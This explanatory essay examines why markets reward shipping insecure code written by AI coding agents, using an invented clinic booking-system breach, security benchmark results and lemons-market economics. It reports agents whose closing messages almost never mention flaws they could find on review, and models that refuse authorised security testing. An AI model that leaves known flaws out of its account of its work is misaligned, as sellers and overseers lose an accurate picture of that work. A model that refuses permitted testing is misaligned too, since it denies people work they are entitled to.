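# Market incentives for shipping insecure AI-generated code and what could correct them

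## How software written by AI agents is made, sold and attacked

AI-generated code is program text that an AI model writes from a description in ordinary language. Much of it now comes from coding agents, AI models with tools to read, write, run and change code with little supervision. Such code can do everything its maker asked for and still contain flaws that let an outsider steal the data it handles. Preventing those flaws takes time and money, and the economics of information security, a field about 25 years old, studies who in a market has a reason to pay for that work. Coding agents make the problem more important because they let people with no training in programming or security sell software. "Security" here means the security of the software that agents produce, not the model's own resistance to misuse.

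### One application, from prompt to breach

The case that follows is invented, though every step in it is ordinary.

Two founders who don't program want to sell a booking system to physiotherapy clinics. They subscribe to a coding agent and ask it for a system that lets patients log in, see their appointments and download their invoices. The company that supplies the model or the agent is the AI vendor. The founders, who use the agent to make software and offer it to others, are the software seller.

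*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a tool works. A language model has tools for reading and editing files and for running commands, and the output of each command goes back into the text the model works from. The agent can therefore write a file, run it, read the error message and try again until the program works. The founders click through the finished site, find that everything works, and put it online without reading the code. Building software by describing it to a coding agent and accepting the result with little or no review is called vibe coding.

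The buyer is a clinic whose manager has watched a demonstration and compared the price and features with those of two rival products. The clinic signs up and loads the records of 3,000 patients into the system. The patients are third parties because they neither made nor chose the software, but an attack on it can still harm them.

A patient looking at an invoice notices that the page's URL ends in `/invoices/1041`. She changes the last digit and gets invoice 1042, with another patient's name, home address and treatment. The program takes the number from the URL and runs something like `SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = 1041`. It checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the invoice belongs to her.

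That missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker make software do what its owner did not permit. The founders could not have found it by using the product as intended, because a patient who opens her own invoice sees the right page. To catch it, a tester has to log in as one patient and check that the software refuses to show another's invoice. Someone describing a booking system to an agent is unlikely to say that patients must not see each other's invoices, because product descriptions list what the product should do.

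The curious patient might report the problem. Someone else might write a few lines of code that request every invoice from 1 to 20,000 and save the replies. This code is an exploit, a program or technique that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and writing it takes no special skill. The attacker then has the records of every clinic on the system and can sell them or demand money for keeping them private. Real attacks through websites are also common. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, lists four routes that together started 88% of incidents at large organisations: exploitation of public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts and exploitation of remote services. Better code would therefore prevent only some of these incidents.

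Once the founders learn of the breach, they ask the agent for a patch, a change issued after release to remove a flaw. The agent adds one condition to the query, `AND patient_id = 77`, where 77 stands for whoever has logged in. Because the system runs on the founders' own server, the patch protects every clinic at once, but the attacker still has the copies already taken. When buyers install software on their own machines, each buyer must also apply the patch, and attackers can use the flaw against anyone who hasn't. There is a large backlog of such work. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, a 2026 blog post, tells organisations to get ready for a wave of patches that will address decades of technical debt, meaning past shortcuts in design and maintenance that eventually have to be fixed.

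Security specialists use two public catalogues to describe flaws like this one. One of them, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists kinds of flaw. The invoice page's flaw is an example of CWE-639, which covers programs that let a user reach other people's records by changing an identifier. CWE-639 is itself a type of CWE-863, incorrect authorisation. Researchers also use these classes to build tests. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues attack small web applications with ready-made exploits, each aimed at a particular CWE class, so a successful attack shows which kind of flaw the program has.

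Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists individual flaws in particular products. Each flaw gets an identifier, such as CVE-2021-44228 for one in Log4j, a widely used logging component. Everyone who runs a copy of the product can use the identifier to check whether they need a patch. Only one copy of the booking system exists, on the founders' server, and flaws in such software usually get no CVE entry. A count of CVE entries therefore misses flaws in much of the software people build by vibe coding.

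### How much code agents write

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, put AI's share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026. The share had been 25% in 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Sun and colleagues cite the 75% as code that agents generated, but *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Pichai described it as code that AI generated and engineers approved. That can include lines a programmer accepted from an autocomplete tool, so 75% is better read as an upper limit on the agents' share at Google. Google's engineers also sign off on the code, which the two founders never did.

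The best figures for developers in general come from JetBrains, which makes programming tools and sells its own coding agent. It surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that about 90% of them used coding agents at work at least once a week and 68% used them daily. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), based on the same survey, estimates that agents write about 47% of these developers' code without human help. That estimate is rough because respondents chose a band, such as 21 to 40%, and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. The averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%, and scaling them to total 100% lowers the agents' share to about 42%. Around 22% of developers had agents write more than four-fifths of their code. The survey also excludes people like the founders, who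 are not developers, and it is hard to say how much software they add.

Professional developers do not always check AI-generated code either. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools and so has an interest in the result, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it (adding it to the project's shared record). The question about trust covered only whether the code worked, which is easier to see than whether it is safe.

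Checking code has become the slow part of making software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different dates. Coding agents raised productivity in writing code, but only part of that gain reached finished software, because reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. A seller who skips review can therefore get to market sooner.

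### The argument for market failure

The case that the market will not correct this by itself has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Coding agents often write insecure code.
2. Buyers cannot tell secure software from insecure software.
3. People other than the seller bear part of the loss when an attack succeeds.
4. AI vendors earn their money from capability that customers can see, and customers seldom see security.

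Conclusion: the parties spend less on security than it is worth to everyone affected.

Some made-up figures illustrate the argument. Suppose a morning of expert review would have cost the founders £500 and prevented an expected loss of £5,000, of which £300 would have fallen on the founders, in refunds and lost customers, and the rest on clinics and patients. The expected loss is the chance of a breach multiplied by its cost. The review is worth ten times its price to everyone taken together, but paying for it leaves the founders £200 worse off. They would pay if clinics gave them more for a reviewed product. However, a clinic that cannot tell whether a product has been reviewed has no reason to pay more, and even a well-informed clinic would count its own losses and might leave out those of its patients.

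The argument depends on some premises more than others. If buyers could judge security and also bore the whole loss from a breach, they would pay for as much security as was worth having, sellers would demand secure output from AI vendors, and the fourth premise would matter little. If either condition fails, spending on security can be too low. The first premise requires only that agents' code contain flaws worth the cost of preventing, not that agents write worse code than people do.

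Most of this reasoning predates coding agents. Its best-known official advocate is the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ that advises the country on computer security. In a May 2024 speech, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the technology market was not working. He argued that companies knew how to build secure products, adding, "We just need a market that supports and rewards it", according to the NCSC press release *National Cyber Security Centre CTO*.

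In its annual review, NCSC (2024) explained why the market produces insecure technology. Vendors know more about the quality of their products than customers do, which economists call information asymmetry. Customers usually put price and features ahead of security, and secure design takes longer and costs more to engineer, so vendors hurry to market. Old weaknesses accumulate, and mergers add other companies' old technology. Some people also believe that society, rather than those who make the investment decisions, should bear the risks of insecure technology. The review compares software with the three-point seat belt, whose patent Volvo gave away because it chose not to compete on safety. Software companies, by contrast, often charge extra for basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

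The NCSC returned to the subject in a 2025 blog post, which said that the cost of underinvestment falls on customers, insurers, government and wider society rather than on vendors. The Record's *UK cyber agency pushes for 'strategic policy agenda' as government efforts stall* covers the post and adds an example from Joe Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank. Makers of internet-connected household devices kept shipping them with easily guessed default passwords until Parliament banned the practice. This example is better evidence than the NCSC's own diagnosis because the remedy was simple and well known. The NCSC based its diagnosis on discussion groups, expert panels and academic research, and its review does not estimate how far spending falls short.

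The NCSC's list of causes closely matches the second and third premises. The National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, also supports the second premise and wants consumers to have security metrics in place of producers' "largely unsupported assertions". The fourth premise is specific to AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that benchmarks for code-writing models often measure whether the code works but not whether it is secure, which may make security a lower priority during training.

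One reply to the argument is that the problem is older than AI. "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap", the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November 2026, as Constantin reports. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* reports that the agency's research found defects per line of code have stayed broadly level while the amount of code in systems doubles about every 42 months. At that pace, the number of defects grows roughly sevenfold in ten years, even without AI. If this is right, coding agents can add to the problem by writing more code of the usual quality, and a remedy aimed only at AI would miss most of the flawed software already in use.

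The other reply is that AI will make security cheap to supply and to check. Horne told a San Francisco conference in March 2026 that well-trained AI tools could write software that is secure by design, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber pros must grasp the vibe coding nettle, says NCSC chief*. He was expressing a hope about later tools, since his agency's blog post the same day called vibe coding, as it then stood, an "intolerable risk" for many organisations. Agents can already do some of the checking. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review vulnerable code that they had just written, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. But the agents had still written the flaws in the first place, and a seller who gains nothing from secure code has little reason to request a review.

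## How often agent-written code is insecure

The first premise is that coding agents often write insecure code. Checking it requires testing both whether the code does what the user asked and whether an attacker can abuse it. Early benchmarks for AI coding tested only whether the code worked. BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which models write the server side of web applications, added real attacks, which succeeded against roughly half of the programs that worked. It gave each model a single request, with no existing project to fit the code into. Newer studies test agents inside real projects, which is closer to how developers use them.

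### Feature requests from real projects

For *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called SusVibes from the history of open-source Python projects. They started with more than 20,000 changes in which programmers had fixed a vulnerability, and kept those that also changed the project's tests. For each one, they took the version just before the fix and had an AI agent remove the feature that contained the flaw and write a request for it. The request describes the flawed version, so it reveals nothing about the fix. The agent being tested receives the request and the rest of the project, on average 236,000 lines of code, and has to write the feature from scratch. After further filtering, 186 tasks remained.

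Functional tests check that the feature works, and security tests check that the old flaw has not come back. The researchers accepted a task only if the flawed human version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the repaired human version passed both. They also read the security tests and rewrote any that accepted only the original programmer's solution. The functional pass rate is the share of tasks on which the agent's code passes the functional tests, and the secure pass rate is the share on which it passes both.

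Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and run it as an agent. Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent harness produced the most working code. Its functional pass rate was 57.0% and its secure pass rate was 11.8%, so on 45.2% of tasks its code worked but failed the security tests. That is 79.3% of its working solutions. None of the other eleven combinations had a secure pass rate above 12.9%.

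One of the failures comes from Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The agent had to write the function that compares a typed password with the stored one. Django's repaired version does dummy work when an account has no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returned an answer immediately in that case, so an attacker can time the responses and work out which usernames exist.

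That is a real vulnerability, but it is much less serious than a page that exposes other patients' invoices, and both count equally toward the 79.3%. The share of solutions with a flaw that would cost someone serious money is probably lower, while the share with any flaw is probably higher because each task tests only for the one mistake that a programmer once made there.

The agents failed even though their instructions already included a general reminder to think about security. When Zhao and colleagues also told the agent which class of flaw to avoid, the secure pass rate rose only to 15.1%, and slightly less of the code worked.

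### Newer agents in the Agent Security League

Claude 4 Sonnet dates from May 2025, which is old for a coding model. The best source on current agents is the Agent Security League, a public ranking that extends SusVibes. Endor Labs, which runs the ranking, sells security tools for coding agents and advertises one of them on the ranking's page, *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. It also has a partnership with OpenAI, whose agents it ranks. The company therefore has something to gain from low scores in general and perhaps from high scores for OpenAI. However, the tasks and tests come from university researchers. *Is AI coding safe?* also reports that Endor Labs reran four of the original combinations before adding new agents, and got secure pass rates within three percentage points of those in an earlier version of the SusVibes paper.

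The full set has 200 tasks from 108 Python projects. Each agent gets one attempt per task and is told to follow good security practice. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code had a functional pass rate of 87.2% and a secure pass rate of 37.4% (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*). Days later, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex had rates of 82.1% and 34.1% (Compagna, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*).

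The table sets these agents beside earlier ones. The last column is the calculation that gave 79.3% above.

| Harness and model | Functional pass rate | Secure pass rate | Working solutions that failed the security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet (original SusVibes) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79.3% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 71.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70.3% |
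| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58.5% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 (as later revised) | 87.2% | 36.9% | 57.7% |

The two Codex rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same harness and scoring rules. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the secure pass rate rose by 14 points, about as much as the functional pass rate. Security is improving quickly, but more than half of the best agents' working solutions still contained the flaw.

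The newest entry, Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, published on 16 November 2026, puts that model level with Fable 5.1 on security. Its functional score is much lower, but that score leaves out 63 solutions that Endor Labs disqualified because the model had recalled the published fix from its training data, so it doesn't show that the newer model writes less working code.

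Disqualifications of this kind are one of several changes the League made to its scoring rules during 2026, which make it risky to compare scores from different months. Originally, the League counted a solution as secure if its total number of failed tests stayed within an allowance for tests known to fail anyway. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) gives an example from Pillow, an image-processing library. The solution counted as secure because it failed two tests and the allowance was three, although one of the two was the security test itself. In June the League began to check the security tests individually and to disqualify more of the solutions that agents had copied or recalled. The secure pass rate of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 23.5% when *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol* (Compagna, 2026) first published it in July, and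 20.1% by September.

Small differences in the ranking mean little. The published percentages fit 179 scored tasks (the League leaves out some whose tests are unreasonably strict), so the revision of Fable 5.1 from 37.4% to 36.9% is a difference of one task. For a score near 37% on 179 tasks, the margin of sampling error is about ±7 points. The harness can matter more than the model's version number. In Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 take two*, Fable 5 has a secure pass rate of 29% in Cursor and 19.0% in Claude Code.

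A study by Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report found similar figures on different tasks. It tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models on 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 83 to 95% of the answers worked, compared with 44 to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24 to 36% both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to expose. Checkmarx, another security company, funded the study and said it had not designed the tests or influenced the conclusions. The agreement with the League makes it less likely that the gap between working and secure code is a quirk of one set of tests, although no buyer or AI vendor paid for either study.

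### Why Veracode's average hardly moved

The longest-running series of measurements seems to contradict the League's progress. Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, has tested more than 100 models. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July, gives an average security pass rate of 56%, compared with 55% in the first report a year earlier.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Veracode gives a bare model an ordinary programming task, without mentioning security, and checks the code for a known flaw. An agent in the League is told to follow good security practice, and it can explore a whole project, run its code and correct its mistakes. A solution in the League also has to work before it can count as secure, whereas Veracode reports the share of tasks on which the model's code was free of the flaw. Veracode's 56% is therefore not a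 secure pass rate in the sense used above, and it does not mean that the models Veracode tested wrote safer code than the League's agents.

Averaging also hides progress, because a new top model raises the average only slightly. Of the eleven models added in the July report, Veracode puts six between 50 and 53% and the best, GPT-5.5, at 68%. The League's headline figure, by contrast, is the score of that month's best agent.

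The choice of flaws also holds the average near the middle. Veracode tests for four kinds:

- SQL injection, where text that a visitor types becomes part of a database command (83% of answers avoided it).
- Weak cryptography, such as an outdated method of encryption (87%).
- Cross-site scripting, where text from one visitor runs as a program in another visitor's browser (15%).
- Log injection, where a visitor's text can forge entries in the program's records (12%).

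Models nearly always avoid SQL injection and weak cryptography, and nearly always commit the other two kinds of flaw, which include cross-site scripting. If the tasks were spread evenly across the four kinds, a model that always avoided two and never avoided the others would score 50%, and its score could stay there even if it became a much better programmer. SQL injection and weak cryptography usually have a standard remedy that a model can learn as a pattern. To prevent cross-site scripting, the model has to follow a visitor's text through the program and recognise where it becomes dangerous.

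The methods also differ. The first report relied on static analysis, in which a scanner reads the code without running it. It can flag code that another part of the program makes safe, and it can miss a flaw that leaves no suspicious pattern in the text, such as the missing condition in the booking system's invoice query. SusVibes and the League run the program and try to exploit it, so a failed test is stronger evidence of a real flaw, but they can find only flaws that someone has written a test for.

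On 29 October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced that the average score had risen to 62%, the first gain it considered meaningful. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compares the July and October figures by type of flaw. Scores for weak cryptography and SQL injection moved by less than a point and cross-site scripting rose from 15 to 18%, so most of the gain came from log injection. The October edition also covered 18 models instead of 11, so part of the change may come from the different selection of models. Vonk adds that neither the announcement nor Veracode's blog post gives the number of tasks per category, which makes a shift of a few points hard to judge.

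### The effect of the surrounding code

SusVibes and Veracode chose tasks on which programmers or models are prone to make mistakes. Ong and Vikati (2026) tested something closer to the founders' booking system by asking Claude Code and Codex to build a web application with logins, file uploads, search and administrator controls. They left the security choices to the agents and ran 33 attacks against the finished product. Applications built on the FastAPI framework withstood 92 to 96% of the attacks, while those built on Next.js withstood 73 to 75%.

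These scores look much better than the League's, partly because the unit is different. An application that withstands 75% of 33 attacks is still vulnerable to about eight of them, and one may be enough to lose the customer records. Even at 96%, one attack succeeds. Ong and Vikati trace about half of the gap between the two frameworks to protections that FastAPI supplies automatically. The same agent, asked for the same product, therefore delivers quite different security depending on the framework, a choice that a non-programmer would hardly notice.

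Existing code has a similar influence. In experiments at ETH Zurich in November 2026, Sun and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only the security of the surrounding code. One set of experiments used real projects in C and C++, languages in which a careless program can read or write beyond the memory it has set aside. Attackers can use such mistakes to crash a program or take it over. The researchers removed code where one of these mistakes had once occurred and asked the agent to fill the gap. Code that did a similar job elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check in one version and lacked it in the other.

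A solution counted as secure if the project still compiled and an input known to trigger the old flaw no longer did so. This is a weaker test of whether the code works than the one in SusVibes. Across five agents, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. The gap ranged from 25 points to 49 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced secure solutions 91% of the time when the similar code was secure and 42% when it was insecure.

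In the other set of experiments, three agents had to write 96 web backends, the server-side part of an application, in a folder that already held other finished applications. The new program did not depend on these applications, and the agent had no need to read them. Insecure applications still lowered the share of solutions that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points compared with an empty folder, while secure ones raised it by 4.4, an average gap of 7.8 points. Agents mostly picked up flaws relevant to the task, and applications with unrelated kinds of flaw made little difference.

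The C and C++ result probably overstates the effect on an average task. The researchers needed projects with similar code for the agent to copy, and an automatic search found such code for only 253 of 804 suitable vulnerabilities. They checked about 50 of these by hand and picked 20. The backend experiment, in which the agent could ignore the other code, is a better guide to the effect on self-contained new work. Where similar code does exist, the same agent will tend to add more flaws to a large old code base that already has many than to a clean one. Sun and colleagues suggest that each accepted flaw may then become a model for later ones, but they measured only one step of this process.

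A one-sentence reminder to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities helps considerably. It raised the share of secure backends for all three agents when there was no neighbouring code. In the C and C++ projects, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure results from 91% to 100% when the surrounding code was secure and from 42% to 68% when it was insecure. The reminder narrowed the gap between secure and insecure surroundings for every agent but did not eliminate it for any.

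Some of the insecurity is therefore easy to avoid. The founders of the booking system would have had to know that the sentence was worth typing, but an AI vendor could include it in every request. However, the League's agents already work under such an instruction and still fail the security tests on most tasks, so the instruction has limited effect on hard tasks.

### The comparison with human programmers

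None of these benchmarks can show that agents write less secure code than people do. SusVibes is the clearest example because it uses only tasks for which a programmer once wrote a version that worked but had a vulnerability. By construction, those first human attempts have a functional pass rate of 100% and a secure pass rate of 0%, which is lower than an agent's 11.8%.

That conclusion would be as wrong as the opposite one. Suppose programmers wrote 1,000 security-sensitive features and got 950 of them right. A benchmark built like SusVibes would draw only on the other 50, so it would not measure how agents compare with people on the 950. The C and C++ tasks in the ETH experiments have the same limitation, because each also starts from a known human mistake. A fair comparison would give programmers and agents the same new tasks, with realistic deadlines, and run the same attacks on both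 sets of results.

Field studies examine AI's role in vulnerabilities found in real software. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) covers code changes in 1,000 leading GitHub projects and several thousand changes linked to CVE entries, which are public records of known vulnerabilities. A classifier estimated from the text alone whether a person or an AI model wrote the code. Some classes of flaw were over-represented in the code it attributed to AI.

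That pattern could appear even if AI and people wrote equally secure code when given the same work, for two reasons. First, the classifier makes mistakes, and much real code is a mixture, with a person editing what a model wrote or the reverse. Second, AI and people do different work. In these projects AI wrote much of the tests, documentation and connecting code, while people kept most of the core logic and the security-critical settings. The different kinds of flaw may simply reflect these different jobs. This division of work could also make AI look safer than it is, if people keep the code in which mistakes are most dangerous.

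Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar starts with a published vulnerability, finds the change that fixed it, and traces the flawed lines back to the change that introduced them. It then checks that earlier change for signs of an AI tool, such as a line naming a coding agent as co-author. These signs are more reliable evidence of authorship than a guess from style, but they show only that a tool took part in the change, and a person may have written the faulty line.

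The method also misses a lot. Some agents sign their work by default, but autocomplete tools generally leave no mark, and developers can delete a signature before publishing. The Radar's count should therefore be read as a minimum, and it will make a tool that always signs look worse than one that never does. Software like the booking system hardly appears in the count because its flaws seldom get CVE entries.

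Even a complete count of vulnerabilities traced to AI would not show how often AI-written code is insecure, because that also depends on how much of the code there is. If the count doubles in a year while the amount of AI-written code triples, the code has fewer vulnerabilities per line. Comparing it with human code would require the number of flaws per thousand lines for both, in similar software searched equally thoroughly. Neither field study provides this comparison.

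The argument for market failure doesn't depend on whether agents write less secure code than people, because the total harm depends as much on the volume of code as on the rate of mistakes. If an agent made half as many security mistakes per line as the programmer it replaced, and the firm then shipped three times as much code, the firm's customers would face 50% more vulnerabilities than before.

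## Whether buyers can observe security

The second premise is that buyers cannot tell secure software from insecure software. In economists' terms, security is a hidden quality, one that a buyer cannot determine before paying. The harm this does to a market depends partly on whether buyers find out later.

Economists sort goods into three groups by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good before they pay, as when they check the size of a table. They judge an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, by trying it. They may never learn the quality of a credence good, even after years of use. Car repairs are a common example, because a driver whose car runs again can't tell whether it needed all the new parts.

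The physiotherapy booking system has qualities of all three kinds. The clinic's manager can read the price and the list of features before buying, and after a month of use will know whether the calendar is reliable. Some security features are also visible before purchase, such as a login that requires a second proof of identity. But the missing check on invoices isn't on any feature list and causes no trouble in normal use. If someone quietly copies the records, the clinic may never find out. Even a discovered breach doesn't prove that the software was insecure, because the attacker may have used a receptionist's stolen password.

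The clinic learns little from a long period without noticing a breach. Suppose that half of all booking systems are secure, and that a clinic notices a breach in a given year with a probability of 1% if its system is secure and 5% if it is not. After one year in which the clinic notices no breach, the chance that its system is secure rises from 50% to 51%, and after five such years it is 55%. Security is therefore mostly a credence quality for the clinic, although a specialist who knew what to try could expose this flaw in a minute.

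### Akerlof's market for lemons

The standard model of hidden quality comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which uses second-hand cars as its example. The owner of a car learns over time whether it is a lemon, or bad car, but a buyer can't tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them, leaving mostly lemons on the market. This process, in which hidden quality drives good products out of a market, is called adverse selection.

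The same thing can happen with software. Suppose secure software costs 110 to make and is worth 130 to a buyer, while insecure software costs 60 and is worth 70. Half of the products on offer are secure. If buyers could tell the difference, both kinds would sell, and each sale of a secure product would give the buyer and seller a combined gain of 20.

Buyers who can't tell secure software from insecure software will pay only the average value, 0.5 × 130 + 0.5 × 70 = 100. At that price an insecure seller makes a profit of 40, but a secure seller loses 10 on every sale and leaves the market. Once buyers realise that only insecure products remain, they pay no more than 70. The gain of 20 from each secure sale is lost, even though buyers wanted secure software and sellers knew how to make it.

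If a share *s* of the products is secure, buyers will pay 70 + 60*s*, which covers the secure sellers' cost of 110 when at least two-thirds of products are secure. A market that starts with at least that share could therefore survive if each seller could make only one kind of product. But a seller who can choose saves 50 by leaving out the security work and still gets the same price. Akerlof points out that the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group, because it raises their average quality, so an individual seller has little reason to supply it.

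With many grades of quality, a market can collapse completely. In Akerlof's own example, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. At a price of 1, owners offer only cars with a quality below 1. Their average quality is 0.5, so buyers value them at 0.75 and refuse to pay 1. The same happens at any other price *p*, because the average quality on offer is *p*/2 and buyers value it at three-quarters of *p*. No cars are sold, although every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

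*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) applied the model to software. Vendors can claim that their products are secure, but buyers have no reason to trust them, so buyers don't pay more for protection and vendors don't invest in it. The argument now appears in teaching material such as CyBOK's *Security Economics KG v1.0.0 webinar slides*, which accompany a reference work on computer security.

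Because copies of a program are identical, a buyer of a popular program can learn from thousands of other users and from the researchers who examine it. This was an early objection to comparing software with used cars. Leichter (2007), in *interesting paper on the economics of security*, quotes a mailing-list message that attributes the car buyer's problem to each used car being unique. But coding agents make it cheap to produce software that hardly anyone else uses. The booking system is closer to a used car in this respect than the software of 2007 was, because it has only a handful of customers and no outside researcher has looked at it.

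### Sellers who do not know either

In Akerlof's lemons model, the car's owner knows whether it is a lemon, but the founders of the booking system have never read their code and may know no more about its flaws than the clinic does. Anderson and Moore had already noticed that vendors often don't know how secure their own software is, but still kept the lemons model.

In *The Market for Silver Bullets*, Grigg (2008) rejected the assumption that sellers know more than buyers about the products they sell, arguing that a buyer's ignorance doesn't show that the seller is better informed. He was writing about products that people buy for protection, such as burglar alarms and security software. His evidence was anecdotal, and he knew of no study that had tested either that assumption or his own view.

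Adverse selection does not arise when sellers know as little about quality as buyers do. Akerlof notes briefly that if both sides have the same estimate of a car's quality, trade continues much as it would if both knew the truth. Suppose every software seller uses a coding agent and spends 60 to make a product, and half of these products are secure, but nobody knows which. Buyers will pay up to 100, so sellers cover their costs and nobody has a reason to leave the market. Half of the buyers still end up with insecure software.

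Whether that is wasteful depends on the cost of finding out. Suppose a reliable review costs 5 and a repair costs 20. Reviewing every product and repairing the insecure half would cost an average of 15 per product and raise the average value from 100 to 130. A seller who could prove this to buyers could charge up to 130 and be up to 15 better off per product. A seller who couldn't prove it would still get 100 and be 15 worse off, so he would do better to skip the review.

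A seller who finds a flaw can also keep quiet about it. Buyers can't distinguish him from the many sellers who never checked, so they can't treat his silence as an admission. Some sellers will prefer not to know about flaws, because once they do, they must either pay for repairs or sell something they know to be unsafe.

Despite Grigg's objection, the lemons problem still partly applies to agent-written software. The founders don't know about the missing check, but they do know that nobody reviewed the code, and the clinic does not. A rival that paid for an expert review knows its code was reviewed, but has trouble proving it. The quality hidden from buyers is how much care the seller took. Someone therefore has to produce information about the software's flaws and convey it in a form that buyers can believe.

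Some of that information is now very cheap to produce. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review vulnerable code the agents had written themselves, they found the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average, not counting general warnings. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 75.8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, 64.2%.

The agents' closing messages seldom mentioned the possible flaw. Claude Opus 5.5's did so in 11.8% of the vulnerable cases and Claude Opus 5's in 5.9%, while those from GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did. Founders who relied on these messages would almost never learn of such a flaw, although one more question would often have revealed it. Sellers with a reason to ask could therefore easily remedy much of their ignorance.

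### Automated review as a buyer's test

Buyers could use the same kind of review to judge a product before they pay. In the market in which half of the products are secure, suppose a test passes every secure product and catches 69.9% of insecure ones. Out of 1,000 products, all 500 secure ones and about 150 of the 500 insecure ones would pass. A product that passed would have about a 77% chance (500 ÷ 650) of being secure.

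Buyers will then pay about 0.77 × 130 + 0.23 × 70 = 116 for a product that has passed. Secure sellers, whose costs are 110, can return to the market if the test costs them less than about 6. So a test that misses nearly a third of insecure products can still bring secure ones back. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), which simulated a market of good and bad AI systems with human participants, similarly concludes that a simple quality badge can reduce the use of bad systems if low ratings reliably identify them.

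However, this calculation treats the numbers of secure and insecure sellers as fixed. If sellers can choose which to be, the test has to be better, because an insecure product costs 50 less to make and sometimes passes. Suppose buyers paid the full 130 for anything that passed and 70 for anything that failed. Security work would then pay for itself only if the test caught at least 83% of insecure products (50 ÷ 60). With a test that catches 69.9%, a seller would earn more on average by skipping the work. But a seller who fails may repair the flaw and try again, so a review can improve products even when a pass is weak evidence of security.

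The 69.9% may also not hold for a review of a finished product. The ETH agents reviewed a short piece of code they had just written, with the whole conversation still available to them, whereas a buyer would need a review of a complete program. If a program had five flaws and an agent had an independent 69.9% chance of finding each, the agent would almost certainly find at least one but would find all five only 17% of the time. Such a review would be much better at identifying an insecure product than at certifying that a repaired one was safe.

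False alarms are another problem. Sun and colleagues asked for reviews only of code that contained the flaw, so their result doesn't show how often agents would report a flaw in secure code. In the example, a false-alarm rate above about 13% would drive secure sellers out again even if the test were free, because too many of them would fail it and have to sell at the low price buyers pay for failed products.

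A reviewer can avoid most false alarms by backing each finding with a working exploit. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) tests whether agents can do this. In one part, the agent gets the source code of an open-source project, with no description of the flaw, and has to produce a file that makes the program crash. The file normally counts only if it crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. In the other part, the agent gets a file that triggers the crash and has to repair the flaw without changing the program's normal behaviour.

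On 5 November 2026 the best model had an overall score of 80.4%. MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.4% at an average cost of five cents per test, compared with $8.54 for the most expensive model. These scores combine finding flaws with repairing them, so they are not detection rates. Also, most of the flaws are memory mistakes that cause a crash, which an automatic check can easily recognise. The booking system doesn't crash when it shows the wrong patient's invoice, so a reviewer has to understand that patients should not see each other's records. Still, the cost of running the agent probably isn't what stops buyers from testing at these prices. Refusals may be a bigger problem, because some providers' models decline such work even in authorised tests, and Vals AI counts each refusal as a failure.

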